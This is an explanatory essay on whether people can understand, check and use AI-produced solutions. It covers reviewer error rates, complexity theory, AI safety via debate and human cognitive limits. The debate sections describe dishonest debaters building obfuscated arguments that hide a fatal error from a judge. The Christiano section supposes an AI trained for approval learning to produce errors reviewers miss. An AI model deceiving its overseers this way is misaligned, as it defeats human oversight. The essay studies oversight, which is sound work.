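# Can people understand, check and use the solutions that AI systems produce?

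## Understanding, checking and using a solution: three different tasks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce proofs, programs, diagnoses and designs that few people could have produced themselves. What people gain from these solutions depends partly on how much they can follow, how reliably they notice mistakes, and how quickly hospitals, courts and companies act on the results. Psychologists, computer scientists, economists and lawyers have each studied part of this question, often under different names.

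For example, a software team may ask an AI coding tool for a program, run it, and find that it does what they wanted, even though nobody on the team can explain why it works. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software developers, found teams that knowingly accept such code. One participant described the routine: "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward."

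Such a team is using the program and has checked the cases its tests cover, but it does not understand the program. Understanding a solution means grasping why it works, well enough to explain it, adapt it and see where it stops working. Checking it, or verification, means establishing that it is correct, with or without understanding. Using it, or implementation, means turning it into a decision, a product, a treatment or further research.

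The gap may cause no problems until somebody has to change the program. Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, describes a team of students on an entrepreneurship course who, by the seventh or eighth week, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. She does not say how much of the code came from an AI. To explain the team's difficulty, she draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who thought a program included both its text and the developers' theory of what it does and how it can change.

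Storey and others call this kind of loss cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the accumulated gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. By that definition, a lack of understanding is a problem only when the work requires that understanding. Developers have always used libraries they had never read, and one person's gap matters little if a colleague can fill it. How much understanding is enough depends on the task, since a team needs little to run a program and much more to repair it.

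People can also check solutions so large that nobody reads them in full. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports using an AI model to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. About 64 copies of the model worked at once. The job took 11 days, output peaked at about 1,300 lines a minute, and the final change added just over a million lines. To check the new code, Sumner relied on tests containing more than a million assertions and on other copies of the model instructed to assume that the code was wrong. He merged the code once every test passed. He has since counted 19 regressions, things that used to work but broke, and the team has fixed them all. The account is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which makes the model and owns Bun.

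Sumner kept the new code close to the old, line by line, so that his team could still maintain it, and much of their understanding carried over. In the project Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, there was no such understanding to carry over, because sixteen AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) wrote a 100,000-line compiler from scratch, with no active human intervention. A compiler turns program text into machine instructions, and this one can build the core of the Linux operating system. Building Linux is a demanding check, and a person could run it without having read any of the compiler's code.

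In other cases too, people can do one of these tasks without another. In 2026, mathematicians encountered AI proofs that they could check before they understood them. A physician may understand an AI system's reasoning about a diagnosis but lack the biopsy needed to confirm it or rule it out. A result that people have checked and understood can go unused for years.

### Comprehension, bias and institutional speed

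The first limit on comprehension is working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. The psychologist George Miller suggested in the 1950s that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan later put the figure at about four chunks, or meaningful groups. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for a reader who recognises the groups. It also reports that capacity varies with the material, from around eight digits to one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan in which people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whatever the length of the list or the size of the chunks. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes that psychologists still dispute how to define the limit.

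Judging by these numbers, even an expert would probably be slow to understand a solution without familiar parts. A person may still be able to understand a long proof, because people write things down, name parts, and learn to see as one chunk what a beginner sees as ten.

People also have limited time and attention. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for how people decide when their information, time and ability to calculate are limited. They often settle for an option that is good enough. A reviewer with forty AI-written changes to read before evening will do the same. How much review a system needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability with either system, people had to review 39.2% of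 one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Even a reviewer with the time and knowledge to find an error may accept it because of bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out, and give more weight to, evidence for what one already believes; a reviewer who reads the AI's answer before forming a view may then look for reasons why it is right. People also become less vigilant when they watch a reliable system for a long time. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth conjectures that language models make this worse, because their fluent explanations and careful hedges look like self-checking and lead the reviewer to relax. He also describes the opposite problem, exhaustion from too much checking, and cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which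 a high degree of oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue.

Institutional speed is the pace at which organisations turn a result into action. It can be a bottleneck, the slowest step that limits the pace of a whole process. Suppose that finding a drug takes ten months and testing and approving it takes fifty. An AI system that finds drugs ten times faster would cut the total only from sixty months to fifty-one. Institutions can also be too slow to control what is already happening. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that AI agents act too fast and in too great a volume for the legally responsible person to supervise, and that the problem becomes acute when one person is responsible for many agents.

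### Limits in principle and limits of time and cost

More money or staff would remove some of these limits. For example, at 200 lines an hour, one careful reviewer would need about 5,000 hours to read Bun's million new lines, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work. Ten reviewers could finish in a few months. Nobody has shown that the code is beyond human understanding, and Sumner had good economic reasons not to wait for a full review.

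A limit in principle would remain however much anyone spent. If the shortest explanation of a result were too intricate for any human mind, hiring more readers would not help. Some delays are also limits in principle. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, however quickly an AI system designed the drug. Limits in principle are easy to confuse with limits of time and cost, because in both cases the observer sees a solution that nobody has understood. More reviewers, training and better tools can ease a limit of time and cost. For a limit in principle, people have to find a way to check or use the solution that doesn't depend on the missing understanding.

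### Human oversight, scalable oversight and proof assistants

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system's work and have the power to reject or correct it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and distinguishes three levels of ambition. The lowest is for a person to take over when the system fails. The next is for the person to detect the system's errors. The highest is for the person to correct the system when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone.

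*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four things an overseer needs, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a fatigued overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. In the paper's own workshops, each participant had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every one and found this method ineffective and frustrating.

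Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the judge then assesses the arguments instead of the underlying task, and adds that the evidence for debate is still mainly theoretical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises an objection to the whole approach, which is that an AI system monitoring another is open to the same failures.

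A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks mechanically whether each step of a formal proof follows from the steps before it. Someone must first translate the statement and its proof from ordinary language into the assistant's language, which is called formalisation. The software then accepts the proof or stops at the step that fails. The person who runs it does not need to understand the argument but must read the formal statement carefully, because the software will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

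Tests give weaker assurance because they cover only the situations somebody thought to try. One of Bun's 19 regressions came from a line that looks almost the same in the old and new programming languages. The line always ran in the old language, but the new language's compiler leaves it out of the finished product, along with the work it did. The tests had not caught the difference, despite containing more than a million assertions.

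### Measuring a reviewer

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer separates right solutions from wrong ones. The miss rate is the share of wrong solutions that the reviewer accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of right solutions that the reviewer rejects or flags. Both are needed because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a reviewer who rejected everything would detect every error.

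Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and flags 10% of the right ones. The reviewer catches 60 errors, misses 40 (a 40% miss rate), and also flags 90 of the 900 right solutions. Now suppose the AI system improves until only 10 solutions in 1,000 are wrong, while the reviewer's rates stay the same.

| | 100 of 1,000 wrong | 10 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
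| Errors the reviewer catches | 60 | 6 |
| Errors that pass | 40 | 4 |
| Right solutions the reviewer flags | 90 | 99 |
| All flags | 150 | 105 |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | 40% | about 6% |
| Solutions read for each error caught | about 17 | about 167 |

If *p* is the share of solutions that are wrong, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged solutions that are wrong is *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]. This share approaches zero as *p* does, unless the false-alarm rate falls too.

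To lower either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate without raising the other, a reviewer needs more evidence about each solution. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models that evidence as the sum of what is known at the start, what a skilled person adds at each step of inspection, and what an automated checker adds. In that model, cutting the miss rate from 40% to 20% while holding false alarms at 10% takes about 1.9 times as much evidence.

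### Why a more accurate AI can be harder to oversee

The users in the example are better off with the better system, because 4 errors reach them instead of 40. But the reviewer's task is harder. The reviewer now has to read ten times as much to catch each error, and about 94 of every 100 flags are false. Whoever has to act on the flags may reasonably begin to ignore them.

Real reviewers also behave differently when errors become rare. In visual search, the task of a radiologist or an airport baggage screener, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are scarce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift in the threshold for reporting a target. People demanded more evidence before reporting one, so misses rose while false alarms typically fell. There was no reliable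 change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. In some of the earlier experiments, the miss rate rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Professionals are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which calls the effect stubborn.

It is unclear how far this applies to people reading AI-written code or medical advice. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told participants after every trial whether they had been right, which seldom happens at work. Small studies also tended to report more extreme effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

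Adding reviewers can help catch errors, but it can also cause more to be missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements reduced most error rates, but in one experiment misses of rare targets increased as the number of judgements grew. This can happen when each reviewer misses more than half of the errors. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of errors, a majority vote misses about 65%, whereas if each misses 40%, the majority misses about 35%.

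Another difficulty is paying reviewers enough to make checking worth their effort. In the economic model of *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a reviewer who makes no effort passes on the AI system's output, so effort improves the result only when that output is wrong. Suppose that checking a solution costs the reviewer a dollar's worth of effort and raises the chance of finding an error from zero to 60%. If 10% of solutions are wrong, checking makes a correct final result 6 percentage points more likely, so the bonus for a correct result must be about $17 to make checking worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, it must be about $167. The required bonus grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

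*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also models a worker whose incentive to make an effort can weaken as the AI system improves. The cost is limitless only if the employer pays for accuracy alone. An employer who can observe effort directly could pay for that instead.

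### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theoretical argument of this sort can prove that, under its assumptions, a payment scheme fails or one task is harder than another. It cannot show whether actual reviewers are as calculating as they are in the model.

Controlled experiments come closer to actual reviewers. Because the experimenter knows which solutions are wrong, they can measure error rates, and they can change one condition at a time to identify causes. But the setting is artificial. The tasks are usually short, the participants may be unfamiliar with the work, and feedback that few workplaces provide can enlarge the effect under study.

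Case reports such as Sumner's show that something is possible, often in more detail than any experiment could. They don't show how often it happens, and people are more likely to write up projects that ended well.

Field data record what people do in their jobs, with real deadlines and consequences. However, an organisation can count the errors its reviewers caught, but not the ones they missed until somebody discovers them. Surveys and practitioners' accounts add what people believe about their own checking, which may differ from what they do. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources of this kind to describe practitioners' accounts, and did not estimate how common the experiences in them are.

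## Theory: is checking a solution easier than finding it?

Recognising a good answer usually seems to take less work than producing one. A crossword solver may spend ten minutes on a clue and confirm the answer in a second. If this were true of every problem, people could use AI systems far more capable than themselves and only check their solutions. Computer scientists have formulated exact versions of this idea and proved some of them. The proofs apply to precisely stated problems, and researchers disagree about how far the results extend to programs, diagnoses and plans.

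### Certificates and the class NP

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, is not prime, but he could not find its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them at a meeting in October 1903. Without speaking, he worked out the number on a blackboard, multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand, and showed that the results were equal. He later said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Someone who tried every prime in turn would have needed more than ten million divisions. The multiplication takes 108 single-digit products and some adding, which a patient person can do in minutes.

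Cole's factors are a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer to make it quick to check. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check. One example is "Does this number have a factor between 1 and *k*?", where the factor is the certificate. "Short" and "quick" mean that the length of the certificate and the number of steps in the check grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists say that such a check runs in polynomial time. For a question of *n* = 100 symbols, a procedure with *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps, and one with 2^*n* steps takes about 10^30.

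NP includes a class called P, which contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Checking a solution is provably easy for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that NP also contains problems outside P, so that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking it, but nobody has proved this. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard either, though good evidence suggests it is. A computer now factors Cole's number almost at once, but no known method lets an ordinary computer do the same for numbers with many hundreds of digits.

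A certificate also gives little understanding. Someone who multiplies Cole's factors learns that the number is not prime, but not how he found them.

### Problems without a usable certificate

Suppose an AI system proposes a 480-kilometre delivery route through sixty towns. Anyone can check the length by adding up the distances. It is harder to check a claim that no shorter route exists, because there is no known type of short proof that works for every claim of this kind. Similarly, in computer security, one working attack proves that a program is insecure, but proving that it is secure means ruling out an attack through every possible input. A reviewer who finds no flaw may have looked in the wrong places.

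In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that finding true statements about a program is harder, in a precise sense, than checking proposed ones. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks. Rice's theorem is an older result that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property. So checking can be easier than finding and still be impossible in general.

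Other solutions have no certificate because nobody can state the goal exactly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that AI coding tools have reversed the classical intuition that checking is easier than finding, because producing complex candidate programs is no longer difficult and checking them reliably is harder. Every test only approximates what the user wanted, and even Sumner's tests for Bun missed some regressions. A complete formal description of the goal would remove the ambiguity, but writing one can take as much work as writing the program, and people often don't know what they want until they see a version that gets it wrong.

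Plans lack such a certificate because it would have to contain facts about the future. A reviewer can check the arithmetic in a proposed pension reform, but will learn only years later whether people retire at the predicted age. A government can sometimes try a plan in one region first, but not if the plan's effects appear only at full scale or nobody can undo it.

### Interactive proofs

A checker who has no certificate can still test a claim by asking questions. For example, a colour-blind person holds two balls that look the same to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess. After twenty correct answers in a row, the colour-blind person can be nearly certain that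 the colours differ, because the chance of guessing correctly every time is about one in a million.

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power answers questions from a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can make random choices. The class IP contains the problems for which an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, while no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP equals PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most experts believe, much more.

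The main technique turns a claim into a sum and tests the sum at random points. Take *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*y* + *xy*, with *x* and *y* each equal to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. Suppose the prover claims that they add up to 8.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, written as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 3*x* + 2, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. To defend the 8, the prover has to give a different formula, such as 4*x* + 2.
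2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 42, and the true value is 32. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so almost any choice of *x* exposes the prover to another false claim.
3. The verifier now asks for *f*(10, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true one is 10 + 12*y*. The prover needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 42, and gives 10 + 22*y*.
4. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 5, and works out *f*(10, 5) without help. It is 70, and the prover's formula gives 120.

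For two variables, this takes more work than adding four numbers. For 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the verifier still needs only 100 questions and one calculation. If the verifier picks from a billion values each time, it will accept a false claim about a formula of this type with a probability of at most one in ten million.

The method depends on the formula having a value at *x* = 10, even though the original question involved only 0 and 1. The claim "This tumour is benign" has no such formula. Interactive proofs therefore let a weak checker establish more about exactly stated problems, but they do not help it check claims about vague goals or an unknown future.

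### AI debate and its theorem

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replace the algebra with a second AI system that argues against the first. The two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and his co-authors call this claim central and say that only experiments can settle it.

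Counting primes shows how a debate can replace an enormous calculation. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts will be wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong count, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge checks that Alice's counts add up in each round, then tests whether that one number is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

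Irving and his co-authors replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure *H*. In the formulas below, *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge sees | When the answer is "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | *H*(*q*) | P |
| A certificate *x* | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| A statement *x* and a reply *y* | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
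| Polynomially many statements and replies | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE |

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that debate gives the right answer, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. The mathematician can choose a judge that suits the problem and applies the procedure without mistakes, but an employer cannot choose a human reviewer this way. Polynomial time also allows very long checks, since a check of *n*³ steps on a question of 1,000 symbols takes a billion steps. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments.

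They list several reasons why people might not be. A judge may keep believing a false statement because it fits what they already thought. Evidence of many kinds may not reduce to a single point of dispute. An argument may also depend on concepts the judge has never encountered. A person who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, can perhaps still see from the form of the sentences that a conclusion follows from three agreed premises. The judge would then be checking without understanding, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

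Their one computer experiment used a machine as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, it was right 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could fake a pixel, so the judge always saw real evidence. The paper notes that people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. When a plan has delayed effects, those effects are often hidden from the judge in the same way.

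In theory, a debate need not take much of the judge's time. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any problem that debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript that the judge must inspect need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. Squaring the length only doubles the number. However, the result still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

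### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters, human or AI, cannot compute everything. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had organised about physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

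Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Like Lucas in 1876, the debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors without finding any. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would defeat a debate, because the judge might notice that the dishonest argument requires a much harder calculation. They could not find a similar giveaway in their physics examples.

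They also give a general method for defending a false statement *F*, which is to choose a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and claim both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, the conditional is false. If *A* is false, the conditional counts as true in formal logic, so only "*A*" is false. Each further round splits every claim in a similar way, which doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false. After ten rounds in total, there are 1,024 claims and one error.

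Random checking does little against such an argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who inspects 20 random steps and accepts every argument that passes will miss the error 98% of the time. The judge would need to inspect 500 steps for an even chance of finding it. Rejecting all long arguments would lower the miss rate, but the judge would also reject honest ones, since a dishonest opponent can always claim that an honest argument has an error somewhere. Random checking works better when a conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, 20 checks will find at least one error nearly two-thirds of the time.

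Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can settle only problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness. Debate therefore loses most of the advantage it was expected to have over an ordinary certificate.

They expect the problem to matter outside puzzles, because experts often know things from experience that they cannot break down into steps a layperson could check. An AI system may likewise have learned a reliable shortcut that it cannot justify to a judge. Their evidence is limited, though, because they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws in the physics arguments, so it is unclear how well hidden the errors were.

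### Prover-estimator debate

One remedy is to make the debaters write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. However, the complete argument, in a form people can judge, has to be short enough to write down. For a large program, this would require documentation that answers every plausible objection to every line.

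*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow one branch of a large argument, but changes the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to the size of the error. The protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's estimate with the probability implied by his estimates in the next round or, in the last round, with a human judgement.

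Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten again, he will be off by about one point. Alice knows her argument contains an error, but she earns almost nothing because she can't show where Bob is wrong.

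Under the paper's main theorem, an honest Alice with a suitable argument is guaranteed a minimum average payoff, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob also has one that limits her payoff according to how often she is right. If she is right on 60% of questions, she gets at most 60% of that minimum, plus a small margin. Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, as long as each claim splits into few subclaims. The computation he needs contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

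A suitable argument must meet two conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, which excludes knowledge that she cannot break down. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

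Proofs are much less stable, because one bad step is enough to ruin them. Training with this method needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates before it gets a useful signal, where *d* is the number of rounds. For a proof of 1,024 steps that Alice halves ten times, ρ is 2, so training needs about as many debates as there are steps. An argument with four levels, in which every claim rests on a majority of five others, all of them true, has 625 claims at the bottom, but ρ is 5/3, so training needs only about 8 debates. Training therefore needs far fewer debates than there are claims when a conclusion has plenty of independent support, but not when it rests on a chain of deductions. The paper suggests leaving the mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant, which would work provided the formal statements match what people meant.

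If an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses. The method rejects any claim that has only unstable arguments behind it, even a true one, to avoid accepting false claims. Its payoffs encourage correct answers on average over many questions, but they don't guarantee that the judge is right about any one of them. That is a weakness for someone who has to decide on a single treatment or plan.

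The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it, because constructing it would require access to the right answers. The theorem itself was not easy to check. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false, and the three authors who joined later found and fixed the error.

### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth on human checking

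Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that checking could make the most powerful AI systems safe to use. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone, he claims that no output people could check would be powerful enough to save the world. He adds that an AGI's outputs take effect through a huge and poorly understood world, so people cannot judge their consequences by inspecting them.

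The point about consequences is sound for plans, policies and new organisms. It applies much less to a factorisation or a machine-checked proof, whose correctness does not depend on later events. Yudkowsky's larger claim covers every checkable output, so a single counterexample would refute it. Software with a proof that it resists a whole class of attacks might be one, since people could check the proof and the software would be valuable. Whether it would be enough to save the world depends on how large the danger is and what would avert it. Even if Yudkowsky is right that no checkable output would be enough, people could still check a great deal of useful AI work.

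Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal and the account of obfuscated arguments, replied that the claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thought it fit badly with experience in research and development, where he believed checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. Asked for examples, he said he believed this was true essentially all the time, but that he had personal experience of only a few fields.

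Christiano's argument is most convincing where a check gives a quick and clear result, as when an engineer runs a prototype or a chemist repeats a synthesis. But his evidence comes from work by people who mostly were not trying to exploit the reviewer's blind spots. An AI system trained to win approval may learn to produce whatever reviewers miss. Suppose a reviewer misses 2% of wrong solutions and a system offers 100 different wrong ones. If the misses are independent, there is an 87% chance that the reviewer accepts at least one. A reviewer who is accurate enough for ordinary work may therefore be inadequate for a system that can keep trying. Christiano's work with Barnes also limits how widely his reply applies, because it describes arguments that people cannot check even with an expert opponent to help them.

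John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to assume that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that this intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is the problem of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. For example, a short program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been unable to settle that conjecture since 1742.

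This refutes the claim that checking is always easier than finding, but a buyer of programs does not have to judge every program. The buyer can refuse the Goldbach program and ask for one that obviously ends, or one that comes with a proof that it stops. Prover-estimator debate deals with unstable arguments in the same way. The buyer loses little by refusing when another supplier or another attempt can provide a solution that is easier to check. But if nobody knows how to check the only effective treatment, or the only fast program, refusing it means going without it. The buyer also needs a rule for telling clear cases from doubtful ones, and a supplier who wants to deceive will look for wrong solutions that the rule classifies as clear.

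Wentworth later returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, and that if Wentworth believed this too, most of his other views about AI would come to resemble Christiano's. Complexity theory cannot resolve this disagreement because it does not measure how often people miss errors in real programs or medical reports, or how much more often they miss them when a capable system has made the errors hard to see.

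## Theory: are some explanations beyond any human mind?

Cole's multiplication did not show how he had found his factors, but a number theorist could explain how he did. Philosophers disagree about whether some solutions have explanations that no human could grasp, even in principle.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can explain. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers" for this reason. He is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done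 for centuries. He considers it an appeal to the supernatural to claim that another intelligence could understand something people never could, even with such help.

The point about speed and memory rests on a result from computer science. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A person with a rulebook, a pencil and enough paper can do the same. If a mind is a kind of program, a person could therefore run any other mind's program.

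However, running a program is different from understanding its results. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word in its answer. A clerk who did one operation a second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first word, and would learn nothing about the subject. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read. Some philosophers reply that the man and his rules together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man can't explain his answers or adapt them.

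Deutsch must therefore also assume that people can make any explanation part of their own thinking. The LessWrong discussion includes two objections. One is that nobody can wipe a brain and reload it, so something built in may always constrain what people can think. The other is that brains are finite, and a limit on quantity becomes a limit on which theories a person can entertain at all. The best support for the assumption comes from history. Physicists learned to reason about curved spacetime, which nobody can picture, using concepts that nobody had in 1700. This shows that human concepts can be extended a long way, but all such examples are explanations that people did manage to grasp.

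### McGinn's cognitive closure and Chomsky's mysteries

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds have fixed limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if minds of that type cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp what an electron is. McGinn also imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never think of atoms.

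McGinn's own example of human closure is how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection reveals conscious states but not how they depend on the brain, and he thinks that studying the brain cannot reveal this either. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is "scarcely conclusive". Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that cognitive closure is an intuition rather than a proper argument. The objection is a little harsh, since McGinn does argue in steps, but at one important step he says only that acquiring the missing concept through introspection "seems impossible".

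McGinn has a good answer to the charge of supernaturalism. He assumes that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness and that a complete theory of it exists, though people cannot reach it. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) also denies that he ever meant the mystery was spooky or beyond science. Everything in the world could have an explanation even if humans cannot understand all of the explanations, and Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural does not rule this out.

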